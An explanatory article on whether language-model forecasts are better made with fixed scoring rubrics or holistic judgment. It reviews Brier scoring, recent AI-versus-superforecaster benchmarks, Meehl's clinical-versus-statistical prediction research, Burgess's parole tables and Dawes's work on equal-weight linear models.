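# Scoring rubrics and holistic judgment in language model forecasting

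## What a rubric forecast and a holistic forecast are

In forecasting research, a forecast is a probability assigned to a future event, such as a 30% chance that a central bank will cut its interest rate in March. Weather offices, banks and intelligence agencies have made such forecasts for decades. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also requested them from language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

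In a holistic forecast, a language model weighs the evidence as a whole and states a probability, with no fixed rule linking the two. In a rubric forecast, the model scores the case on a fixed list of factors, each with its own scale, and the probability is based on those scores. The psychologist Paul Meehl drew the same distinction for human experts in the 1950s, calling the two methods clinical and statistical prediction. People who build forecasting systems still disagree about whether rubrics make forecasts more accurate or only easier for outsiders to check. A rubric might also do neither, and only make a weak forecast look precise.

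### One question, four forecasts

In a hypothetical case, two neighbouring states have just signed a ceasefire, and someone asks a language model whether it will still hold in 90 days.

The quickest method is to ask the model only for a probability. Nobody can then tell which facts the model based it on, or whether it used any.

More often the model reasons first. It searches the news, writes a few paragraphs about the history of the conflict, the monitoring mission and the politics in both capitals, and then gives a probability. Those paragraphs are the rationale, the forecast's written explanation. They help a reader follow the model's thinking but do not determine the probability, because a reader could agree with every sentence and still choose a much higher or lower number.

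A rubric forecast uses a list of factors that the rubric's designer wrote before anyone looked at the particular case. For a ceasefire, the list might include whether an earlier truce between the same parties collapsed in the past year, whether outside monitors are on the ground, whether both armies have pulled back, and whether armed groups remain outside the agreement. The model scores each factor, reviews its scores and chooses the probability itself. Readers can see how the model scored each factor, but not how much each one counted towards the probability.

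The designer can also write a rule for the last step, an approach called mechanical combination. The model scores the same factors, and the rule converts the scores into a probability, perhaps by adding them up and looking up the total in a table, so identical scores always give the same forecast.

| Method | Factors | Scores | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare probability | None stated | None | Model's judgment |
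| Reasoning, then a probability | Whatever the model brings up | None, only prose | Model's judgment |
| Scored factors, model picks the total | Fixed list | Model's judgment | Model's judgment |
| Scored factors, fixed rule | Fixed list | Model's judgment | Fixed rule |

Rubric and holistic forecasts differ in how structured they are, and a forecast can be both. A model that scores a fixed list of factors and then chooses the total by judgment is still making a holistic forecast, even though it uses a rubric.

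### Gathering, scoring and combining

A considered forecast requires finding evidence, judging what each piece indicates, and combining those judgments. A designer can fix any one of these steps and leave the others open. For the ceasefire, she could require the model to consult the same conflict database and official statements every time, then let it reason as it likes. She could also fix the scoring of factors that can be counted, such as last week's shooting incidents, and leave the scoring of others, such as a government's sincerity, to the model. Even a fixed rule for combining the scores depends on judgment, because someone has to choose the factors, scales and rule, though only once, in advance, rather than for each case.

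A system can combine evidence mechanically without having a rubric in the strict sense. One example is AuditForecast, a scaffold that Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*. (A scaffold is the program around a model that sets its steps, searches, tools and output format.) The agent first derives a starting probability, where possible from a quantitative model; for a question about a share price, that means a standard model of how prices move. It then looks for developments that the quantitative model leaves out and gives each one an odds multiplier, the number by which that piece of evidence multiplies the odds of the event. A fixed formula combines the starting probability with the multipliers. There is no fixed list of factors, so the agent finds new ones for every question and decides how large each multiplier should be.

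### Keeping score

One outcome cannot prove a forecast of 70% right or wrong, so researchers score forecasters over many questions. Most work on language model forecasting uses the Brier score. The score for one question is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) treat this as the score of an uninformed forecaster.

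Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. If she believes that an event has a 70% chance and states 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she states 90% to look decisive, her expected score is worse, at 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

The score combines two abilities, calibration and discrimination. A calibrated forecaster's probabilities match how often events happen, so about 80% of the events they put at 80% occur. A forecaster who discriminates well gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster can have either ability without the other, as three invented people illustrate. They answer the same ten questions, and five of the events happen.

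| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 50% on all ten | 5 of 10 occurred | 0.250 |
| Ben | 80% on five, 20% on the other five | 4 of the first five occurred, 1 of the others | 0.160 |
| Cleo | 99% on Ben's first five, 1% on the others | Same as for Ben | 0.196 |

Ada is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are no help because they don't separate likely events from unlikely ones. Ben is equally well calibrated and can separate them. Cleo separates them as well as Ben does but is far too confident, which loses her 40% of the advantage she would otherwise have over Ada. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination, plus a term for how uncertain the questions were. Cleo's score is 0.036 − 0.090 + 0.250 = 0.196, and Ben's is 0.160 because he has no miscalibration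 penalty. Benchmarks such as *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which poses questions about simulated worlds, still cite Murphy's paper.

Cleo's fault is easy to fix. Anyone with a record of her past forecasts can fit a rule that pulls her 99s down towards 80, a procedure called recalibration. This can't fix Ada's forecasts. A rubric that only improves calibration should be judged against recalibration, which is much simpler.

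Counting correct calls would miss all this. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), two versions of one forecasting model, trained with different reinforcement-learning methods, picked the right side equally often, but one had a better Brier score. Models also err in different directions. *rTaste* (2026), a test in which AI agents designed research experiments and forecast the outcomes, found that the probabilities from GPT-6 Astra and three other models were higher than the rates at which the events occurred, while those from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were lower. A rubric that made every forecast more cautious would help some of these models and harm others.

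### How well language models forecast now

Language models are usually compared with superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. When Karger and colleagues launched the ForecastBench benchmark in 2024, superforecasters beat the best language model (p < 0.001), and the best models did about as well as the median member of the public. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the gap had narrowed to 0.017 Brier points by January 2026, and they projected parity for November.

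Parity came sooner, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026. The institute, which runs the benchmark, could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI (one-sided p = 0.41 in a test of equal accuracy), with entries from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which often concern one-off events. ForecastBench's other questions come from data series such as share prices and conflict counts, where AI systems have an obvious advantage because they can read tables without tiring.

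Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best AI 68.8 on the benchmark's index, where 100 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. Ordinary people averaged 62.8. The best AI was therefore about level with superforecasters, but both were far from perfect. A forecaster would also score 68.9 by giving 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every one that did not.

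The institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. Its superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so a statistical adjustment has to link the two sets. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are really data look-ups, and that systems may be relying on the market's own price. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer. Cassi's system used the market price openly in January. When its forecast differed a lot from that price, a model reviewed the forecast and could change it, which improved the score by nearly 0.01 Brier points.

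Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of the old baseline by giving professionals and bots the same questions in the same season. In the newest result, from 1 December 2026, a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points a question behind a team of ten professionals (p = 0.935; Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A deficit of 0.26 therefore means that the bots' probabilities were about a quarter of one percent lower on a typical question, for example 59.8% where the professionals said 60%. In the second quarter of 2025 the deficit was 20.03, which is roughly 49% from the bots where the professionals said 60%.

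The scores are very close, but the season's data can't show which team is better. A p-value of 0.935 on so small a gap implies a margin of error of around six points either way, so the data are consistent with a modest real lead for either team. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

Other recent comparisons of human and AI forecasters have mixed results. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported in August that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup then under way. He works with one of the competing companies, and he likens such placings to exhibition results. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, from November, reports that human forecasters did better than the best AI agent on 126 questions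 from the betting site Polymarket, with Brier scores of 0.134 and 0.147. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that experts still place AI below top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how likely a market crash is if one party wins the election. He adds that both human and AI forecasters have kept underestimating the pace of AI research.

### Which steps the leading systems fix

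Almost all the systems at the top of these tables use scaffolds, which are programs built around the model. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised forecasters. His July post on Astral Codex Ten, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, cites an older estimate of nine months. Since scaffolds are now standard, the open question is which steps they should prescribe.

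The two entries that tied for second place on ForecastBench in January, behind the superforecasters, used very different methods. xAI gave its model the question and some search and coding tools, collected eight forecasts and averaged them. Cassi's program broke the question into sub-questions, wrote search queries, filtered the results for relevance and recency, and passed them to several models. Another model then read their reasoning and produced the final forecast. Cassi fixed much of how the information was gathered, but on this account neither team asked its models to score a fixed list of factors. In xAI's case, averaging several holistic forecasts was enough to tie for second place.

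De Neufville gives a reason to expect more structure to help. He argues that human forecasters often fall back on judgment because the proper analysis would take too long, and that a model that can do a week's research in half an hour has less need to do so. His argument supports using explicit base rates, meaning counts of how often similar events have happened. It is less clear that it supports using a formula to produce the final number, since a model can do all that analysis and still choose the number by judgment.

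Cao and colleagues ran tests that bear directly on that last step. With the model GPT-5.4, AuditForecast scored better on Polymarket questions (0.1225) than an agent that searched, reasoned in prose and named a probability (0.1342). The two methods also differed in how they searched and chose a starting probability, so the improvement can't be attributed to the formula alone. A narrower experiment kept the rest of the scaffold but let the agent choose the final probability from the factors itself, and the score worsened from 0.0764 to 0.0815. That experiment covered only 37 events, though. If each event counted equally, a different outcome on just one where the two forecasts were ten percentage points apart could have erased the difference.

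## How formulas compare with experts in studies of human prediction

Cao and colleagues' 37 events are too few to settle whether a formula or a forecaster should turn factors into the final probability. Researchers have studied the same step in human experts for about a century, with much larger samples, starting with studies of parole.

### A parole score from 1928

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board to find out which facts in a prisoner's file were associated with breaking parole. He read 3,000 files, 1,000 from each of three prisons, and recorded 21 factors for each man, including the type of offence, the length of sentence, the size of his home community and his work history. Most later accounts rely on the data for the 1,000 men from the Joliet prison.

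Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, explains how Burgess awarded points. Burgess divided each factor into classes and calculated the parole violation rate for each class. A man earned one point for a factor only if his class had a lower violation rate than the whole prison. At Joliet the overall rate was 28.4%. Men with no work record violated at 44.4%, casual workers at 30.3%, irregular workers at 24.3% and regular workers at 12.2%, so only irregular and regular workers earned the point for work history. Burgess then added up the points, giving every factor equal weight.

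This was a rubric with scores combined mechanically, though some of the scoring still took judgment. For the factor "social type", someone had to sort the men into classes such as hobo, ne'er-do-well, gangster and farm boy. Vold doubted that a second person would have sorted 1,000 men the same way.

Men with high totals violated parole less often than men with low totals. Of the 68 men with 16 or more points, one violated parole, compared with 19 of the 25 men with four or fewer.

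Prison psychiatrists had also predicted how the men would do on parole, and Burgess compared their hit rates with his own. His score produced a prediction for every man, but the psychiatrists could call a case doubtful, and nobody knows how often they did. Turning points into a yes or no requires a cut-off, and published accounts of the study give different hit rates because they use different cut-offs. Paul Meehl's figures match a cut-off of seven points in the Joliet table reprinted in *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955), while those in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) match a cut-off of ten.

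| Who or what predicted | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Score, violation predicted below 7 points | 76% | 69% |
| Score, violation predicted below 10 points | 86% | 51% |
| Success predicted for everyone | 71.5% | No such predictions |

With a cut-off of ten, the score is about as accurate as the better psychiatrist in each column and decides every case. With a cut-off of seven, it is less accurate about successes and much more accurate about violations, but it predicts only 110 violations among 1,000 men.

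Most men kept their parole, so a board that predicted success for everyone would have been right 71.5% of the time (last row of the table), compared with 72.2% for the ten-point cut-off and 75.7% for the seven-point one. At best, the score removes about 15% of the errors made by predicting success for everyone. Schuessler reports a similar average, 16%, across 22 published parole tables.

The score works better as a source of probabilities. Using the violation rate of each man's points group as his forecast gives a Brier score of 0.158, compared with 0.204 when every man gets the prison's overall rate. Even this comparison favors Burgess's method, because the points, the group rates and the test all come from the same 1,000 men.

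### Meehl's question and his first answer

Meehl used Burgess's study as one piece of evidence in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. As Recht restates it, Meehl asked whether experts or rules based on past frequencies predict more accurately under three conditions. The prediction is a choice from a short list of outcomes, usually yes or no. The expert and the formula use the same fixed set of data. Accuracy is averaged over many cases, so a brilliant prediction about one patient counts as one success.

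He distinguished the kind of data from the method of combining it. An interviewer's impression can go into a formula if the interviewer records it as a score. He also distinguished actuarial rules, which rest on past frequencies, from the wider class of mechanical rules, which only have to be explicit enough for a computer to follow. A tax threshold and a rubric with made-up weights are both mechanical but not actuarial.

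In the conclusion of his book, which Pollock reproduces in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl reported finding between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict his criteria were. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. He and William Grove later decided that the exception rested on inflated statistics and should count as a tie. Meehl was cautious about generalising, since nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training or school, return to crime, or recovery from psychosis.

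Theodore Sarbin compared an equation with counsellors in predicting the first-term grades of 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk put each student's high-school rank and aptitude-test score into the equation, which Sarbin had fitted to an earlier class. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, had the same two numbers, plus further test results, personality and interest inventories, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. For women, the correlation between predicted and actual grades was 0.70 for the equation and 0.69 for the counsellors. For men, it was 0.45 for the equation and 0.35 for the counsellors, but the sample of 73 men is too small to establish that gap with much confidence. The counsellors' extra information gave them no measurable advantage over the equation.

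Two other studies come closer to a language model filling in a rubric, because people scored the factors by judgment and a formula only combined the scores. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes the first, Wittman's 1941 scale for predicting how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy. Its 30 items ranged from the duration of the illness to highly interpretive judgments about character, and Wittman set the weights by judgment from earlier studies. Across 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatric staff about 45%. The staff also rated the outcomes, which probably raised their hit rate.

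In the second, skilled readers of social-work case files rated clients on several fairly complex factors from a first interview. A crude index built from those ratings correlated 0.52 with the clients' later progress in a new sample of 47. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the same interviews, their predictions had no validity, and the readers did not agree with one another. They could evidently recognise the relevant features of a case but failed to combine them into a valid prediction.

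### What the larger reviews counted

Grove and Meehl then summarised a much bigger review, which Grove and four colleagues published in full in 2000. It covers 136 studies and 617 comparisons, on subjects from medical diagnosis and parole to job training and the bankruptcy of firms. Grove's team included a study only if it reported at least one human and one mechanical prediction about the same people. They left out any study in which the formula used information that the expert lacked. In most of the studies, the expert had all the information used in the formula and more.

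Grove and Meehl took the median difference between formulas and experts in each study. They counted a win only if the difference was at least as large as the gap between hit rates of 50% and 60%, or between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. Formulas won 64 studies, experts won 8, and 64 were ties. The eight expert wins had no subject or type of expert in common. Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to the experts' extra information, though they allowed that a sympathetic reader could see a few areas where judgment does better. Experts with more training or experience did no better against the formulas.

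A formula that was right 58% of the time would count here as tied with an expert who was right 50% of the time. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the journal version by Grove, Zald and colleagues, reports an average advantage of about 10% for mechanical methods. Formulas clearly outperformed experts in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis.

In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 56 years of research on clinical judgment. They compared experts only with statistical formulas, whereas Grove's team had accepted any mechanical scheme. According to Recht, 52% of the 48 predictions they tallied favoured the formula, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the clinician. The two reviews must share many studies, so the second is only partly a new test.

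A 2013 meta-analysis by Nathan Kuncel and three colleagues compared formulas with judgment in hiring and university admissions. In these settings, an interviewer or committee usually forms an overall impression of a candidate, or a formula combines the same test scores and ratings. The average correlation between predicted and actual job performance was 0.44 for formulas and 0.28 for judgment, even though many of the judges knew the job and the organisation well. Formulas therefore accounted for about 19% of the variation in performance and judgment for about 8%, the squares of the two correlations. This gap is larger than Grove's average suggests, and the judges were doing a routine part of their work.

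In research from 1970 to 2000, formulas were also better than experts overall at predicting violence by people with mental disorders. The margin was modest, and results varied widely between studies.

### Why averages favour a rule

Recht thinks this record is unsurprising because the way the comparisons are set up almost guarantees it. His argument uses a standard result from statistical decision theory.

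Take N cases, each with some recorded data x and an outcome y that is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. First, put all cases with identical data into one group. Call the number of cases in a group n, and the share of them in which the event happened q. Next, notice that a method that uses only the data must give every case in a group the same prediction p, since the data offer no way to tell the cases apart. If S(p, y) is the score for one prediction, the average score over all cases is a weighted sum over the groups:

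average score = sum over groups of (n / N) × [q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)]

Each bracket contains only its own group's p, so a forecaster can find the best prediction for each group separately. That prediction depends only on q and the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, the bracket equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. The best forecast for each group is therefore the rate at which the event occurred in that group, which is what an actuary's table contains. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the way the scoring rule determines the best method once everyone agrees to judge by averages.

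An expert can beat the best formula that uses the same recorded information only by giving different forecasts to cases that look the same on paper. Within a group of such cases, this worsens the expert's Brier score by the variance of the forecasts and improves it by twice their covariance with the outcomes. The expert's distinctions therefore help only if twice the covariance exceeds the variance.

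Of the 110 Joliet men with 11 points, 25 violated parole. Forecasting 22.7% for each of them gives a Brier score of 0.176. Suppose a psychiatrist splits them into two equal groups and forecasts 10% for one and 35% for the other. If his split is unrelated to who violates, the score worsens to 0.191. If 6 men in the first group and 19 in the second violate, it improves to 0.162, because he knows something that the 21 factors leave out.

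Recht's proof applies only in hindsight, however, because nobody knows q until the outcomes are in. It shows that some table would match or beat any expert who uses only the same data, but not that the table a parole board built last year would do so. With 21 yes-or-no factors there are more than two million possible combinations, far too many for 1,000 men to fill. Burgess therefore pooled all men with the same total, which amounts to guessing that they are alike. An expert could in principle guess better. The evidence that experts usually haven't comes from the reviews, not from the proof.

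### Questions the argument does not reach

Meehl thought expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. A rule can estimate how likely a ceasefire is to last 90 days, but someone first has to recognize that this is the question worth asking, and they can't get that from a table of past cases.

The data also have to be in a form a formula can use. In Meehl's clinic, a person had to watch the patient's face and write down a rating. Recht points out that language models can now process written medical records, so a rule can use much more material than it could in 1954. In a rubric forecast, the language model does the observing and rating that the clinician did.

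Some questions have no past cases from which to estimate q. Recht says that if the new cases are wholly unlike the old ones, the expert and the actuary are both stuck. This may slightly underrate experts, who can reason from causes or analogies. But the meta-analyses don't show how well experts do this on such questions, because they include only studies that have a mechanical prediction to compare with the expert's.

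Outcome rates can change even where past cases are plentiful, as happened in Illinois. The state's parole board began using Burgess's kind of table in 1933, alongside a psychiatrist's report and a hearing. In *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, Burgess (1936) reported that violations at one prison were 18.8% below the table's figure, even after he allowed for the board's preference for good risks. He credited careful selection and better supervision. Schuessler describes less favorable checks, including one by Michael Hakeem, who followed 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940 and found violation rates consistently lower than a 1938 table had projected, by about 13% on average.

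Those errors were in calibration and can be corrected. Lloyd Ohlin devised a form of recalibration for Illinois, a yearly adjustment based on how many men violated in their first year out. Barkev Sanders had found a worse problem in the federal prisons. He built a table from 5,683 men released in the year to June 1934 and applied it to 2,838 men released in the following six months. In the first group violation rates rose steadily as scores fell, but in the second the pattern was erratic. His scores no longer put men in the right order of risk, which recalibration can't fix.

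### Objections to the comparison

The most common complaint is that the studies compared formulas with weak or hurried experts. Meehl raised it himself, noting that an undescribed Bavarian physician in one study might not be representative of clinical judgment. Only five of the studies he reviewed scored the experts individually. In one of these, 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 first-year students after interviews of 45 minutes to an hour. Eleven were less accurate than an equation with two variables, and the other three were more accurate by margins that could be due to chance. However, the counsellors were graduate students. At Harvard in 1936, one of three members of the dean's office did slightly better than an equation in predictions for 100 students.

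Meehl replied that someone always comes first in a group of equally mediocre guessers, and that only a study over time could tell skill from luck. Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments of the 2010s were that kind of study, and most of the forecasters who came top in one year remained well ahead in the next. So excellent human judges can be identified, at least in world politics. The older reviews offer little evidence about such people, since most of the studies tested whichever professionals were available.

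Another objection is that some formulas were tested on the data that produced them, which makes any formula look too good. This is a fair criticism of some of the early work. In the social-work study, the index's correlation with progress was 0.62 in the sample used to build it and 0.52 in the new one. But only seven of Meehl's multi-variable studies used weights fitted efficiently to data. In the other eight, researchers set the weights by judgment or some other rough method, which leaves less room for overfitting. Sarbin avoided this problem by testing his equation on a new class. Grove and Meehl consider the problem negligible in Burgess's study because he did not fit his weights. They describe his points as reflecting expert opinion about each factor, but on Vold's account the points came from the men's own violation rates, which would make the formula look slightly too good.

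Critics also say that the average gap is too small to matter. Half of Grove's studies were ties and the formulas' average advantage was about 10%, so an organisation might reasonably prefer to keep its experts. Grove and Meehl answer that formulas are cheaper, so a tie should count in their favour. Recht adds that formulas won by a wide margin more often than experts did. The cost argument applies poorly to language models, because a holistic forecast costs little, while a rubric takes somebody's time to design, test and update. In a tie, cost would favour the holistic forecast.

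Finally, experts see things that the formula omits. In *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, Manski and Sheshinski (2023) consider doctors, who usually know more about a patient than a treatment guideline takes into account. If doctors used all of that knowledge perfectly, leaving the choice to them would be better than imposing the guideline, but if they use it badly, the guideline may be better. Theory alone can't settle which is true, and the evidence from human judges is discouraging. In 1934 Ferris Laune collected prison inmates' hunches about how 150 men they knew would do on parole. When researchers later checked the records of 110 of them, the hunches had done slightly worse than Burgess's points, and neither method was much better than the overall rate. A forecaster who notices something the table omits, such as the broken leg in Meehl's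 example, will sometimes beat it, but knowing more about a case has seldom been enough to make experts more accurate than formulas.

### Political experts against simple rules

Political forecasters seldom handle thousands of similar cases, as parole boards and admissions offices do. The main evidence on political forecasters is Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the 1980s until 2003, he collected more than 80,000 probabilities from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a country's growth rate staying about the same, rising or falling. Tetlock compared the experts with several mechanical forecasters. One gave all three outcomes the same probability. Others used base rates or assumed that the latest trend would continue, and the most sophisticated were statistical models of how each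 quantity changes over time.

On average, the experts did barely better than assigning equal probabilities to every outcome, and specialists on a region did little better than well-read outsiders. Tetlock also measured discrimination as a percentage of the score perfect foresight would get. Ben, the well-calibrated forecaster in the earlier example, would get 36%. The best human forecasters reached about 20%, the crude trend rules 25% to 30%, and the statistical models 47% on average. Tetlock found no subject on which people clearly beat even the crude rules.

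The format of Tetlock's questions helped the rules. He needed questions that he could score in bulk, so many concerned quantities with a recorded history, such as growth, debt or military spending, which can always be extrapolated. ForecastBench's data-series questions are similar. For a one-off event like the ceasefire, there may be only a few dozen loosely comparable cases and no series to extend. Tetlock's results are a good reason to have any forecaster, human or machine, start from the base rate or the recent trend, but they are much weaker evidence that a hand-made rubric will beat judgment on a one-off event.

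The older studies also compared formulas with weaker forecasters. The experts who lost to formulas in the reviews were mostly ordinary professionals, and Tetlock's experts did scarcely better than chance. The best language model systems now score about level with superforecasters, so a formula that would have beaten a prison psychiatrist might still lose to one of these systems.

It is unclear which side of Meehl's division a language model belongs on. His clinical judgment was whatever went on informally in a specialist's head. Grove's team counted any computer program as mechanical if its predictions were exactly reproducible. A language model is a program, but it usually gives somewhat different answers when asked the same question twice, and its developers did not fit it to a table of past ceasefires. The human studies suggest specific faults to look for in its holistic forecasts, such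 as treating identical cases differently or scoring individual factors well but failing to combine them. Only experiments on models can show whether they have those faults to the same degree as the Minnesota counsellors.

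## Equal weights, fitted weights and consistency

A formula can beat an expert because it weights the factors better, or because it applies the same weights to every case while the expert's weights vary. Someone designing a rubric needs to know which, because finding good weights takes data and effort, but any fixed rule is consistent. Burgess's parole score gave one point per factor and did reasonably well. In the early 1970s psychologists in Oregon tested the question more directly by building formulas whose weights they deliberately did not optimize.

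### Five data sets and some careless formulas

Dawes (1979) reviewed this work in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. A linear model multiplies each factor by a weight and adds up the results. Dawes called a model proper if its weights were chosen to fit known outcomes as closely as possible, usually by regression, and improper if they came from anywhere else, such as a hunch, a random number generator or a decision to make them all equal.

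In 1969 the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon, where Dawes worked, rated 111 graduate students it had admitted a few years earlier. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated 0.19 with these later ratings, although only 23 of the students had comparable committee ratings. Dawes then tried a formula with three facts from the application files: a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. The formula's scores correlated 0.38 with the later ratings when he used regression weights and tested them on students whose data had not been used to fit them, and 0.48 when he used equal weights.

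In a 1974 paper, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan fixed only the sign of each weight, so that every factor counted in the sensible direction, and chose its size at random. They built 10,000 such formulas for each of five data sets and averaged their validities. In an earlier talk on the same simulations, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), Dawes recalled that the idea had at first seemed too absurd to test, and that the results "surprised hell out of me". The table also includes models of the judges, which are formulas fitted to their past judgments and used in their place.

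| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
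| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not reported |

In every data set, random weights matched or beat the judges, and equal weights beat random ones. The second result was inevitable because the equal-weight formula is in effect the average of all the random ones. Regression beat equal weights only for the psychiatric patients, where there were 78 patients for each factor, compared with nine students for each factor in the data set on grades.

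The experimenters set each ellipse's value by multiplying size, shape and greyness in pairs and adding the products, so the true rule was not a weighted sum. An equal-weight sum still correlated 0.97 with those values.

Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing factors and at knowing whether each one raises or lowers the outcome, but bad at combining them. He cited a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did. The social workers' case files had shown the same pattern.

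### Why the weights matter so little

The reason is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a rubric has k factors, each standardized by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Factors that count against the event are then reversed, so that a higher score always means the event is more likely. Let r₁ to rₖ be the factors' validities and ρ the average correlation among the factors.

With the outcome on the same scale, the covariance of the plain sum with the outcome is the total of the validities. The variance of the sum is k, which is 1 for each factor, plus k(k − 1)ρ, which is one ρ for each ordered pair of factors. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the outcome's standard deviation is 1, so:

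validity of the equal-weight sum = (r₁ + … + rₖ) / √(k + k(k − 1)ρ)

Suppose three factors have validities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 and an average correlation of 0.3 with each other. With equal weights, their combined validity is the sum of the validities, 0.9, divided by the square root of the variance of their sum, 3 + 6 × 0.3 = 4.8, which gives 0.41. The best possible weights are 0.33, 0.19 and 0.04, and they give a validity of 0.44. Equal weighting therefore loses only 0.03 of validity, even though the best weight for the first factor is about seven times that for the third.

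This happens because different weighted sums of the same factors tend to rank cases in nearly the same order. The validity of any weighted sum equals the validity of the best one times the correlation between the two sums. Here the equal-weight sum and the best sum correlate 0.92. Even X + 2Y and 2X + Y, which give double weight to different factors, correlate 0.80 if X and Y are unrelated and 0.89 if X and Y correlate 0.3. Accuracy hardly changes near the best weights, since the loss grows with the square of the error in the weights. Dawes borrowed the term "flat maximum" for this.

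By the same formula, the choice of factors matters more than their weights. Adding a fourth factor with a validity of 0.3, correlated 0.3 with the others, raises the equal-weight validity to just under 0.44, almost as much as perfect weights on the original three would. Adding one with a validity of only 0.05 lowers it to 0.34. If all the factors are like the good one, the validity of an equal-weight sum cannot exceed 0.3 / √0.3, or about 0.55, however many there are, because each new factor increasingly repeats the others.

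### What it costs to estimate weights

The 0.44 in the example is the result for someone who knows the best weights. Anyone else has to estimate them from past cases, and the estimates contain errors.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, estimated how much explained variation equal weights lose compared with the true weights. He assumed uncorrelated factors with true weights spread uniformly between 0.25 and 0.75, and a forecaster who used 0.5 for all of them. The expected loss per factor is the average squared difference between the true weight and 0.5, which is 1/48 of the variation in the outcome. (Wainer printed 1/96 because he left the density of the uniform distribution out of his integral.) With three such factors, the best weights would explain 81% of the variation, and equal weights would explain about 6 percentage points less. The assumptions suit few real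 problems, since a fourth factor that strong would typically push the explained variation above 100%.

His second argument is more useful. Regression weights fit some of the noise in their sample, and a few unusual cases can change them a lot. Equal weights avoid both problems because they don't come from the sample. Wainer also credits Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, who showed in 1975 that equal weights often beat regression weights on new cases and almost never do drastically worse.

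In the three-factor example, regression weights must be fitted on about 50 past cases, or 17 per factor, to predict new cases as well as equal weights do. This estimate comes from an approximation that the statistician Michael Browne published in 1975, and it agrees with the 15 to 20 cases per factor that Dawes took from simulation studies. By the same approximation, regression weights have a validity on new cases of about 0.37 when fitted on 20 past cases, about 0.39 with 30 and about 0.43 with 100.

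Burgess had data on 1,000 men and 21 factors, so he could probably have gained something from fitted weights. A ten-factor rubric for ceasefires would need 150 to 200 past ceasefires, all scored on the same factors, before fitting weights was worthwhile. Few political questions have that many comparable cases.

### When equal weights fail

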